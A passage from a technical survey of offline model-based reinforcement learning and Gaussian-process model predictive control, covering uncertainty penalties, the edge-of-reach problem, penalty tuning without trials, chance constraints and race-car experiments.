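Here $\rho$ is how often the pair occurs when the policy runs in the model, $d$ is how often it occurs in the log, $d_f$ is its frequency in the mixture used for training, and $\beta$ is a weight. With an equal mixture of the log and the policy's rollouts, a pair that makes up 2% of the rollouts and never appears in the log loses $2\beta$. If it also makes up 2% of the log, it loses nothing, and at 4% of the log it gains $0.67\beta$. The correction depends on how familiar a pair is, so COMBO also penalises unfamiliar pairs that the model predicts correctly.

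With a large enough $\beta$, the average learned value over starting states is a lower bound on the true average. A further result guarantees that the policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, to within a margin that depends on the amount of data and the model's error. *COMBO* acknowledges that the necessary $\beta$ may be quite large.

COMBO achieved a return of 5,309 on halfcheetah-jump, about a third more than MOPO. When the training data came from a robot arm opening a door and the task was to close it, COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL. On D4RL, it had the highest score of the reinforcement learning methods on nine of the 12 datasets. The table averages the scores reported in *COMBO* over the three robots.

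| Log | Behaviour cloning | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 101.5 |

The figures for MOPO and MOReL come from their own developers, who tuned them differently. MOPO averages 36.7 here, but Qiao and colleagues later got 59.7 from it on 15 D4RL datasets, so some of the gap between the two methods may be due to tuning and implementation.

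*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MOBILE, which keeps the ensemble but measures its disagreement by the effect on estimated return. MOBILE estimates the return from each network's predicted next state and bases the penalty on how much these estimates differ. If the networks disagree by ten centimetres about a robot's position on an open floor, the penalty is small because the estimated return is nearly the same everywhere. If they disagree by a few millimetres about whether a foot clears a step, the penalty is large because the robot could either walk on or fall. Sun and colleagues report that this measure was much closer to the true error in the value update than earlier measures, and that MOBILE beat earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and in NeoRL, another offline benchmark. *VIPO* (Chen, Wang and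 colleagues, 2025) uses inconsistent value estimates at an earlier stage, to train the dynamics model itself.

*DOMAIN* also avoids estimating the model's uncertainty. It argues that earlier methods are too conservative because they ignore differences between simulated samples. To be less pessimistic, it changes how often training draws each simulated sample, which adjusts the size of the penalty on simulated data.

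The 2026 method from Fang and colleagues combines a hard stop with a soft penalty. Its model assigns each combination of state, action and next state an *energy*, which is low for plausible transitions and high for implausible ones. Training contrasts each recorded next state with slightly wrong ones, so that the energy rises steeply just outside the data. A rollout ends if even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold. Below the threshold, the method subtracts a multiple of the spread between the ensemble's value estimates, much as MOBILE does. An energy model can also represent two distinct outcomes, such as a foot that either grips or slips, whereas a network trained on squared error would predict their average. Fang and colleagues report higher scores on standard benchmarks, with the clearest gains where the dynamics are irregular or the data sparse.

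Stopping in this method is a milder penalty than HALT because it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible value, so the policy has an incentive to avoid the boundary. In a task where most steps have negative rewards, for example because they use fuel or time, stopping would be better than continuing, and the policy could gain by entering the states that the stop is meant to keep it out of.

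## Setting the penalty and testing the policy before use

MOPO's theoretical penalty weight does not apply to ensemble uncertainty, so the user has to choose the weight, along with the rollout length and the number of networks. The best value of each depends on the others. Researchers usually choose them by running trained policies in the real environment, which someone with only logged data cannot do. Testing the policies in the learned model is a poor substitute because training has already fitted them to that model, including its errors.

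### How the settings interact

Longer rollouts let a policy learn from the later consequences of its actions, but they also give it more chances to exploit a wrong prediction. Lu and colleagues found that model errors spike along a Hopper rollout and that predictions can become accurate again afterward. A penalty that is large at the spikes can therefore make long rollouts usable. The group's automatic search chose penalty weights from 0.21 to 39 and rollouts of 5 to 47 steps, often far from MOPO's usual weight of 1 and rollout length of 5. The search also chose the uncertainty measure and ensemble size, and together these choices raised the average score on 12 D4RL datasets from 34.2 to 65.2.

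Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty weight and the rollout length together in *ADM-v2*. Their dynamics model predicts several steps ahead directly from one state and a sequence of actions, so it feeds its own predictions back in only once every two to six steps. Its uncertainty measure is the spread among predictions that start from different earlier states. The table shows some of their D4RL scores for the medium Hopper log.

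| Rollout length | Weight 0.05 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 85.7 | 98.2 | 88.9 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 87.7 | 98.2 | 104.2 | 89.3 |
| 200 | 76.1 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 104.2 |
| 1,000 | 69.4 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 107.6 |

Of the nine penalty weights tested, the best rose from 1 for five-step rollouts to 20 for rollouts of 500 steps or more. A weight tuned on short rollouts will therefore probably be too small for longer ones. The scores come from a single log, and those for neighbouring settings often differ by several points, so the trend is more reliable than any one score.

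Ensemble size rescales some uncertainty measures and also affects how well the networks represent the range of plausible models. Lu's search chose ensembles of 6 to 13 networks, and no single size was best everywhere. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used rollouts of up to several hundred steps and gained more from large ensembles. The average D4RL score was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

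### States at the edge of reach

No penalty weight rescued the one-step rollouts in the table. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely explanation. Most methods of this kind start rollouts of $k$ steps from recorded states and use them to train a Q-function with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

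Suppose no policy can reach a certain state before step $k$. That state appears in the simulated data as a next state $s'$, but never as a starting state $s$. Training uses its value as a target without correcting it. If the value is too high, the error spreads to earlier states, the policy learns to head for the overvalued state, and the values keep growing. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

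To test this explanation, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The penalty was then zero because the model had no errors. MOBILE's score on the medium Hopper log fell from 106.6 to 17.2, and its scores on three Walker2d logs fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8, although the usual theory would predict better policies. The exception was HalfCheetah, where scores on two of the three logs hardly changed.

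Two further results suggest that the values are the cause. When Sims and colleagues trained on a Walker2d log without a penalty, the learned values would have required simulated rewards of about $10^8$, but the actual rewards stayed below 10. They also built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane, with 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. Training failed even with perfect dynamics, but it succeeded when they supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

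The proposed remedy, RAVL, trains several Q-functions and uses their lowest estimate as the target. The Q-functions tend to disagree at states where none of them has been trained, so the lowest estimate is a cautious choice there. RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on the same nine logs when using the true dynamics, and it roughly matched the best penalised methods when using learned models.

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties work on these benchmarks largely by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. They accept that model errors may matter more elsewhere, since the benchmark models are very accurate.

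Another remedy is to simulate whole episodes, if the model is good enough. Using 1,000-step rollouts and a penalty, Lin and colleagues averaged 87.6 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 83.7 for the best earlier method they tested. On nine NeoRL datasets, they averaged 79.0, compared with 70.3. With an ordinary ensemble as the model, rollouts of the same length cut MOPO's D4RL average from 70.3 to 36.5.

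A heavy penalty can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On the medium Hopper log, the ordinary ensemble with a penalty weight of 50 scored about 104 at every rollout length from 10 to 1,000. Even the better model, ADM-v2, needs enough data. It scored 96.6 with a tenth of the Hopper log recorded during learning, but only 12.7 with a twentieth.

### Training without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question pessimism itself. Many pessimistic methods can be seen as maximising return in the worst model, or nearly the worst, that fits the log. The Bayesian alternative maximises the average return over plausible models:

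$$\max_\pi\, \min_{M}\, \eta_M(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[\eta_M(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\eta_M(\pi)$ is the policy's return in model $M$, and $P(M\mid\mathcal D)$ is the probability of that model given the log $\mathcal D$. A policy optimized for the average return also needs memory, so that it can use its past observations to infer which model resembles the real system and adapt as it acts. Problems of this kind are called *Bayes-adaptive*.

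One example is a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls per episode. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the log contains no pulls of arm 1. The predictions of an ensemble of reward models agree for arm 0 but differ for arm 1, where the uncertainty is roughly ten times as high. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls arm 0 and gets a total reward of 50 on average. An agent trained without a penalty tries arm 1 briefly, then keeps pulling whichever arm seems better.

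One simple strategy is to pull arm 1 ten times, stay with it if it pays out at least six times, and otherwise switch to arm 0. If every payout probability for arm 1 is equally likely, this strategy earns about 60 points on average. It earns about 90 if arm 1 pays out with probability 0.9, and 45 if arm 1 never pays out, so it loses at most five points on average compared with always pulling arm 0. For a walking robot, however, the equivalent of trying arm 1 might be a fall, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

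The NEUBAY algorithm trains a recurrent policy, which can remember a whole episode. Each rollout uses a single network from the ensemble throughout, so the policy can learn to identify which network is generating the rollout. NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, but it ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the largest disagreement on the logged data. It then uses the learned value estimate in place of rewards from the remaining steps. A normalisation layer limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without this layer, predictions on one HalfCheetah log diverged after about ten steps.

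Long rollouts also reduce the harm from errors in the learned values, because the value at the end of an $H$-step rollout has weight $\gamma^H$ in the estimated return. With a discount of 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, the rollouts became shorter, the learned values became far too high, and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

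NEUBAY achieved the best mean score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But its averages were below the best pessimistic method's on all four groups of tasks, including D4RL locomotion (80.1 against 83.6) and maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9). It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage, which many robot logs have.

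The results do not show that penalties are harmful in general. A small penalty left NEUBAY's D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4, while a weight 25 times larger reduced it to 57.4. On the medium Hopper log, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. These comparisons are biased towards training without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that case. Those settings include low learning rates and large shares of recorded data, which also limit overestimation. Memory made less difference than the bandit example suggests. Without it, the average fell to 75.8 on D4RL but rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. For locomotion, long rollouts seem to matter more than adaptation.

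### Evaluating a policy in the model

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by the final policy's performance in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Lu's group also tested a single setup on all 12 datasets, with 20-step rollouts and a rule that adjusts the penalty weight automatically. It averaged 49.0, above MOPO's 34.2 but below the 65.2 from tuning for each dataset. Taking the better of two setups for each dataset gave 57.8, but identifying the better one again requires the real environment. Copying published settings is also risky because they can vary greatly between datasets. The penalty weights in ADM-v2 range from 0.05 for random HalfCheetah data to 100 for random Hopper data.

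*Offline policy evaluation* estimates a policy's return from the log alone. The model-based version runs the policy in the learned model for full episodes and averages the returns. Fitted Q-evaluation needs no dynamics model because it learns a policy's value directly from the log. Lin and colleagues tested the model-based version on DOPE, a benchmark of policies with known returns. The table gives averages over 15 logs. Regret is the return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate, as a fraction of the range of returns.

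| Method | Normalised error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

A model can rank policies well even when its estimated returns are wrong. On the medium Hopper log, ADM-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.89 but an error of 0.58. On the expert Walker2d log, its rank correlation was only 0.15, so the average rank correlation across logs doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking on a particular log.

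Lin and colleagues also bound the evaluation error. With a discount of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, predicting five steps at once reduces the coefficient on model error from 19,800 to about 4,040, though the smaller coefficient multiplies the largest error over one to five steps. The coefficient on the distance from the behaviour policy does not shrink. It is 20,200 as printed, or about 40,000 with a drift term that the proof omits. High accuracy on recorded states therefore guarantees little about a policy that visits other states.

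The deeper problem is that testing a policy in the model used to train it is circular. In the earlier example, a model fitted to a log without falls predicted a return of 100 for the robot instead of 50.25, and evaluating the policy in the same model gives 100 again. A second model, fitted to other trajectories from that log, can reveal errors specific to the first model but not errors caused by gaps in the log. It would probably make the same mistake here because those trajectories contain no falls either.

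DOPE avoids part of this difficulty because its policies were not trained in the models under test. Lin and colleagues provide some evidence for policies that were. During training on two logs, ADM-v2's estimated returns stayed close to the real returns, while other models' estimates did not.

Model returns are also useless for choosing the penalty weight. Let

$$F(\lambda) = \max_\pi\big[\hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big]$$

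be the best penalised return at weight $\lambda$. Since $\epsilon_u$ is never negative, $F$ can only fall or stay level as $\lambda$ grows. The same is true of the unpenalised model return of the policy that achieves the maximum. Choosing the weight by either measure therefore favours the smallest one, and zero if that is an option.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tuning the model, the uncertainty estimate and the policy settings without any trials. It uses predicted value to tune the policy settings. According to the paper, predicted value is unlikely to be accurate for offline methods in general, because their policies are typically neither optimal for the Bayesian average nor robust to model uncertainty.

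### Choosing settings from the log alone

The following procedure combines these findings. The sequence as a whole is untested, so it provides a starting point and no guarantee.

1. Split the log by whole trajectories. Fit one model for training and another for evaluation, preferably with a different architecture, and keep some trajectories out of both.
2. Fix the uncertainty measure and the ensemble size before the penalty weight, because changing either can rescale the penalty. Divide the uncertainty by its average over the log, as Ni and colleagues do, so that weights are easier to compare between logs.
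3. Let each rollout continue until its uncertainty exceeds the largest value in the log. If most rollouts end within a few steps, improve the model or use several Q-functions, as in RAVL.
4. Estimate a starting weight from the held-out trajectories. The telescoping lemma requires $\lambda u$ to be at least $\gamma|G|$, where $G$ is the model's one-step error in value. In a nearly deterministic system, the difference between the learned values of the predicted and recorded next states gives a rough estimate of $G$. Choose the smallest weight that satisfies the condition for, say, 95% of held-out transitions.
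5. Train policies with several weights around that value, no more than a factor of two apart, and with several random seeds. Keep the rollout rule fixed, because changing it also changes the best weight.
6. Run all the policies for full episodes in the evaluation model, with the starting weight from step 4 as a common penalty. Reject policies that depend on a few lucky seeds or show the warning signs described below. If the scores are close, prefer the policy trained with the larger weight.

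The fourth step is also limited, because the learned values may be wrong and the held-out trajectories still come from the behaviour policy. If a few supervised trials are possible, it is better to use them to compare the remaining policies than to confirm the one with the highest model return.

### The penalty on real robots

Li and colleagues tested the penalty weight $\lambda$ on ANYmal D and on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. Their model, RWM-U, trains on eight-step predictions. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the disagreement between the model's five networks. They trained the policy with PPO, a simpler algorithm related to TRPO that also limits each policy update.

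In Li and colleagues' experiments, a penalty weight of 1 worked well, but the usable range was narrow. At 0.5 or less, policies exploited the model and then collided or failed to walk on the real dynamics. At 2 or more, the robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements. Li and colleagues found the best weight by testing policies on the real dynamics, so their study does not show how to find it from logged data alone.

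They also compared the full method with the same policy optimiser and world model without the uncertainty penalty, using simulated tasks and four kinds of log, from random to expert behaviour. Without the penalty, the policies for the two walking robots led to collisions and falls. A robot arm that had to reach a target was less affected when the log covered the task well. Edge-of-reach values alone cannot explain the walking failures, because the model predicted high rewards while the robots performed badly. In the experiments by Sims and colleagues, the rewards were ordinary and only the learned values exploded, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

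On the physical ANYmal D, the best offline policy scored 0.91, clearly better than the 0.79 of the policy that had collected the real data. A policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88, so the offline policy's lead over it is only about as large as the reported spread of 0.03.

### What a badly set penalty looks like

Training logs should record the model return with and without the penalty, the uncertainty along rollouts, and the learned values. If there are no real trials, the best return in the dataset provides a reference, although a good policy may exceed it.

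| Logged quantity | Too little penalty | Too much penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model return without the penalty | Rises far above the real return | Stays near the return for standing still |
| Uncertainty along rollouts | Rises as the policy improves in the model | Falls to the lowest levels in the log |
| Simulated behaviour | Fast or unusual movements that the log doesn't support | No movement, or small ineffective steps |

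The learned values help to distinguish model exploitation from the edge-of-reach problem. If they exceed the highest possible return (100 for rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99), value learning has failed, even if the dynamics model is accurate. Values that agree with the simulated rewards, together with a suspiciously high model return, suggest errors in the model instead. Low uncertainty does not rule out exploitation, because the uncertainty estimate can miss these errors.

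A policy that stands still can get a reasonable average return. ANYmal D's reward gives a weight of 1 to matching the commanded speed and 0.5 to matching the commanded turning rate. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s, a stationary robot gets almost nothing for speed but the full 0.5 for turning rate. It also avoids most of the deductions for tilting, jerky commands and unwanted contacts, and its uncertainty penalty is low if the log includes standing. Plotting actual speed against commanded speed makes the failure easy to see.

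## Planning with a Bayesian model: predictive control under uncertainty

A penalty weight is hard to choose without trials, partly because it has no natural unit. In model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process, the designer can instead set a limit, such as a wall that the robot must not hit, and the probability with which the robot must respect it. The planner then keeps a distance from the limit that depends on how uncertain the model is about the planned movement.

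### One planning cycle

Let $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ be the mean and covariance of the predicted state $i$ steps ahead. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the standard cycle, which runs as follows:

1. Measure the current state. Set $\mu_0$ to the measurement and $\Sigma_0$ to zero.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, predict the mean and covariance at every step of the horizon.
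3. Tighten each constraint by a margin that grows with the predicted covariance.
4. Adjust the actions, repeating the prediction and tightening, to find the lowest expected cost for which every predicted mean satisfies the tightened constraints.
5. Execute the first action and start again.

The margin comes from a *chance constraint*, which requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability. Suppose that a cart's position must be at most 1 m with a probability of 95%. If the predicted position is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, 95% of it lies below $\mu + 1.645\sigma$, so the requirement becomes

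$$\mu \le 1 - 1.645\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the mean may be at most 0.84 m. With 0.4 m, it may be at most 0.34 m. For a limit $h^\top x \le b$ on a state with several coordinates and a required probability $p$, the same reasoning gives

$$h^\top \mu_i \le b - \Phi^{-1}(p)\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_i h},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction $p$ of a Gaussian lies.

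The margin depends on where the plan takes the cart. Suppose the model's error in the cart's displacement has a standard deviation of 5 cm per step on a dry floor, which the log covers, and 20 cm on a wet floor, which it doesn't. If the errors are independent, their variances add over the steps.

| Steps ahead | Highest mean allowed, dry floor | Highest mean allowed, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 m | 0.67 m |
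| 2 | 0.88 m | 0.53 m |
| 3 | 0.86 m | 0.43 m |
| 4 | 0.84 m | 0.34 m |

If the cart has to reach 0.8 m in four steps, a plan across the dry floor satisfies the constraint and a plan across the wet floor does not. The planner therefore avoids the unfamiliar route without needing a penalty on uncertainty. Replanning also relaxes the limit as the cart moves. After one action, a new measurement resets the covariance to zero and the original fourth step is only three steps away, so its limit on the wet floor rises from 0.34 m to 0.43 m.

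A chance constraint has this effect only near a limit. If the wall were 10 m away, both routes would satisfy the constraint, and only the cost could distinguish them. A quadratic cost partly does, because the expected squared distance from a target is the squared distance from the mean to the target plus the variance. In the example, the variance adds 0.01 on the dry floor and 0.16 on the wet floor.

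When uncertainty is large, there may be no acceptable plan. If the cart must stay between −1 m and 1 m with a probability of 95%, the margin is $1.96\sigma$ on each side, and no mean position satisfies the constraint once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.51 m. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), which studies batch processes, reports that chance constraints can be over-restrictive when data are sparse and limits are tight. Its controller replaces some of them with heavy penalties in the objective, so it can still act, but it no longer enforces the chosen probability for those constraints.

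A 95% probability of meeting the constraint at each step also doesn't guarantee 95% for the whole movement. If violations are independent, the chance of at least one over 20 steps is 64%. A safe way to keep the total below 5% is to allow 0.25% per step, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.81 standard deviations. On the wet floor, the limit four steps ahead would then be −0.12 m, so the cart would have to back away from the wall. Many controllers use the weaker per-step guarantee instead.

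### Carrying uncertainty along the horizon

The Gaussian process variance applies to one step from a known state and action. From the second step onwards, the starting state is itself uncertain, and the dynamics can enlarge or shrink that uncertainty. The simplest way to include this effect is to *linearise* the dynamics around the predicted mean:

$$\Sigma_{i+1} = A_i \Sigma_i A_i^\top + V_i + \Sigma_w.$$

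Here $A_i$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, $V_i$ is the Gaussian process variance at the planned state and action, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the system's own noise.

The first term can dominate. In a one-dimensional system where each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a derivative of 1.1 makes deviations grow by 10% per step, and the total standard deviation reaches 26 cm after ten steps and 73 cm after 20. A feedback law that corrects deviations from the plan might reduce the derivative to 0.8, and the standard deviation would then level off at about 8 cm. Planners often include a simple feedback law in their predictions. Without one, the predictions leave out the controller's later corrections, and the margins become needlessly wide.

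Linearisation works poorly where the dynamics curve strongly. Suppose the predicted next state is $1 - z^2$, where $z$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope at 0 is zero, so linearisation predicts a next state of 1 with no spread. The correct mean is 0.75 and the correct standard deviation is 0.35. *Moment matching* computes both exactly and uses a Gaussian with those values. For the squared-exponential kernel, it needs no sampling because the integrals have closed forms. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, warn that linearisation can make predictions too narrow, while Scampicchio and colleagues show an example in which it makes them too wide.

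A Gaussian has only one peak, so even with the right mean and variance it can't represent a foot that either grips or slips. *Sampled trajectories* can represent both outcomes because the planner simulates many runs. It then counts how often they violate a limit. This takes more computation, especially when the planner compares many action sequences.

| Method | Prediction for $1 - z^2$ (mean, standard deviation) | Can represent two separate outcomes | Can keep one model error throughout a run |
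|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | 1, 0 | No | Not in its usual form |
| Moment matching | 0.75, 0.35 | No | Not in its usual form |
| Sampled trajectories | 0.75, 0.35 with enough samples | Yes | Yes, if each run uses one sampled model |

The last column matters because the usual methods treat the model's errors at different steps as independent, but a wet floor probably shifts every displacement in the same direction. If the shift is the same at each step and has a standard deviation of 20 cm, the total after four steps has a standard deviation of 80 cm instead of 40 cm. A cart with a planned mean of 0.34 m would then have a 21% chance of passing the 1 m limit, instead of 5%.

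Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the independence assumption can severely degrade the uncertainty estimate. Drawing one function from the Gaussian process and using it for a whole simulated run avoids the assumption. But in their 2025 review, they knew of no standard MPC controller that did this, only controllers whose horizon shrinks towards a fixed end time.

### PILCO, probabilistic MPC and PETS

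Deisenroth and colleagues showed with PILCO how much a controller can gain from including model uncertainty in long predictions. PILCO trains a policy instead of planning at run time. It starts with random actions on the real system, fits a Gaussian process to the recorded data, and uses moment matching to predict the state distribution under the current policy. Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so PILCO can use the gradient of the expected cost to improve the policy. It then runs the improved policy, refits the model with the new data added, and repeats. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

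*Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) provides evidence that accounting for the model's uncertainty helps. On a simulated version of the cart task, PILCO needed about 16 seconds of data and the paper's algorithm, Black-DROPS, needed about 20. Versions of Black-DROPS that ignored the model's variance needed more data and gave less consistent results.

Kamthe and Deisenroth (2018), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control*, replaced PILCO's fixed policy with replanning. They treated the predicted mean and covariance together as the state of a deterministic system, so that standard optimal control methods could find the actions. This also let them impose explicit constraints on states and actions. They report state-of-the-art data efficiency.

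PETS, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), extended the approach to neural networks, which can handle more data than a Gaussian process. For each candidate action sequence, PETS simulates a set of trajectories through an ensemble of networks and averages their rewards. It then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats the search. On HalfCheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a common model-free algorithm. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Trajectory Control* (2023) attributes PETS's advantage over an earlier planner to its probabilistic ensemble, since both used the same kind of search but the earlier planner used a deterministic network.

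All three methods optimise an average over plausible models, which is different from avoiding uncertainty. Suppose one action earns 70 points in each of five models, while another earns 100 in four of them but makes the robot fall in the fifth, earning nothing. The second action has the higher average, 80, so a planner that averages will choose it. A chance constraint that limits the probability of a fall to 5% would rule it out.

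Uncertainty can even lower the expected cost. PILCO uses a cost that levels off far from the target, for example $1 - e^{-d^2/2}$ at a distance of $d$ metres. The expected cost then depends on the predicted position as follows.

| Mean distance from target | Standard deviation 0.1 m | Standard deviation 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0 m | 0.005 | 0.55 |

An uncertain prediction has a lower expected cost than a precise one when the system is far from the target, because it includes some chance of success, and a higher expected cost when the system is near it. This encourages exploration early in learning, and PILCO can correct a bad prediction with data from the next real run. An offline learner can't collect new data, so averaging over models is not enough to keep it near the data it has.

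### Cautious MPC on miniature race cars

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, combined replanning and chance constraints with an existing physical model. They write the dynamics as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + B\big(g(x_k,u_k) + w_k\big),$$

where $u_k$ is the action, $f$ the *nominal model* from physics, $g$ the *residual* that the Gaussian process learns, and $w_k$ noise. The training targets are the differences between the measured next states and the nominal predictions. The matrix $B$ restricts the correction to coordinates where the nominal model is likely to be wrong.

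For a remote-controlled race car, this greatly simplifies the learning problem. The car's position and heading follow from its velocities by geometry, so the Gaussian process only has to correct three velocities. It takes those velocities, the motor command and the steering angle as inputs. The nominal model also makes it possible to drive the car and collect data before any learning.

Hewing and colleagues first drove with the nominal model alone, which was poorly tuned and led to several small collisions with the track boundary. They then trained the Gaussian process on 325 data points and compared the controllers over 20 laps each.

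| Measure | Nominal controller | Gaussian process controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The cautious controller was faster overall even though the nominal one reached higher top speeds, because the nominal controller often had trouble braking for slow corners. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of caution from that of a more accurate model, since the nominal controller had neither.

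Planning 30 steps ahead every 20 ms required several shortcuts. The controller linearised the dynamics and summarised the data with ten points along the previous plan. It also computed the variances from the previous plan, so the margins stayed fixed while the optimiser chose new actions. The margins were one standard deviation wide and applied only to the first 20 steps. In two dimensions, an ellipse of that size contains 39% of a Gaussian. For a single straight track edge, the margin corresponds to an 84% probability of staying inside the edge, below the 95% in the cart example.

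The method's formula for several simultaneous constraints also needs checking before implementation. Dividing an allowed violation probability of $1-p$ equally among $n$ constraints requires a margin of $\Phi^{-1}(1-(1-p)/n)$ standard deviations for each. Hewing and colleagues print $\Phi^{-1}(p/n)$, which is negative for $p = 0.95$ and $n = 4$ and would loosen the constraints.

### Faster solvers and a full-size vehicle

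*L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) presents software that connects Gaussian processes and neural networks to a fast MPC solver. In a 100-second racing simulation, the nominal model had the wrong type of drive and too much tyre grip. The Gaussian process controllers used this same model plus a learned correction.

| Controller | Laps | Crashed | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | No | 5.9 ms |
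| Nominal model | 20.4 | Yes | 6.0 ms |
| Gaussian process, no data | 15.7 | No | 6.6 ms |
| Gaussian process, 400 points | 19.4 | No | 11.9 ms |

This comparison does isolate the effect of caution, because with no data the learned correction is zero, so the controller has the same mean prediction as the nominal one and differs only in its margins. The margins prevented the crash but reduced the distance covered by almost a quarter. With 400 data points, the controller regained most of that distance. A physical car at 1:24 scale behaved similarly. It stayed near the centre line without data, then drove faster and cornered more sharply once it had 400 points.

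Lahr and colleagues also tested a full-size vehicle in a double lane change at 30 km/h. The nominal controller tracked the path poorly and put a high load on the actuators. They then fitted a Gaussian process to 136 points from the driven path and required a 95% probability of staying within the path limits at each step. Tracking and comfort improved, and the computation took 8.2 ms, well within the 20 ms control cycle. The test covered one manoeuvre at moderate speed, with training data from the same path, so it is stronger evidence that the method can run in real time than that it is safe on unfamiliar roads.

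Like the earlier race-car controller, the fast solver holds the margins fixed during each optimisation step and updates them afterwards, so it can't account for how a different action would reduce the uncertainty. Accounting for this was part of what made the cart avoid the wet floor. Lahr and colleagues note that their car slowed down without data only because the tighter track limits forced it towards the centre line. This type of planner keeps its distance from known limits but doesn't favour better-known routes.

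### Why caution is not a proof

A margin based on the model's standard deviation is too small if the model underestimates that deviation. If the model gives 0.1 m when the correct value is 0.4 m, the cart may plan for a mean of 0.84 m, which leaves a 34% chance of passing the 1 m limit. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate the risk with a simulated car on hilly ground, where part of the terrain is missing from the data. An unsuitable kernel setting made the terrain predictions overconfident. With a well-tuned Gaussian process, a margin of two standard deviations stopped the observed violations of a speed limit but raised the driving cost. Adding data from the missing terrain lowered the cost again. The absence of violations in a simulation doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

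Hewing and colleagues chose practical approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees". They considered existing stricter ways to propagate a Gaussian process very conservative and too demanding to compute. Even perfect propagation would leave a gap in the guarantees, because the constraints cover only the planning horizon. A race car can satisfy every constraint for the next 0.6 seconds and still be going too fast for the corner just beyond. At the next cycle, there may be no plan that keeps it on the track.

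The review by Scampicchio and colleagues lists about thirty applications of MPC with Gaussian processes. Only seven have some form of closed-loop guarantee, and all seven are simulation studies. One way to obtain a guarantee is to plan with the mean prediction alone and assume a fixed upper bound on the model's error. *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees* (Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen, 2019) uses this approach to prove stability and constraint satisfaction, even when the model is updated during operation. The proof needs a bound that holds with certainty, whereas a Gaussian process variance only indicates that large errors are improbable. SafeMPC instead predicts sets that contain the possible states with high probability and requires every plan to end where a known safe controller can take over.

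## Proving that a planned trajectory stays safe

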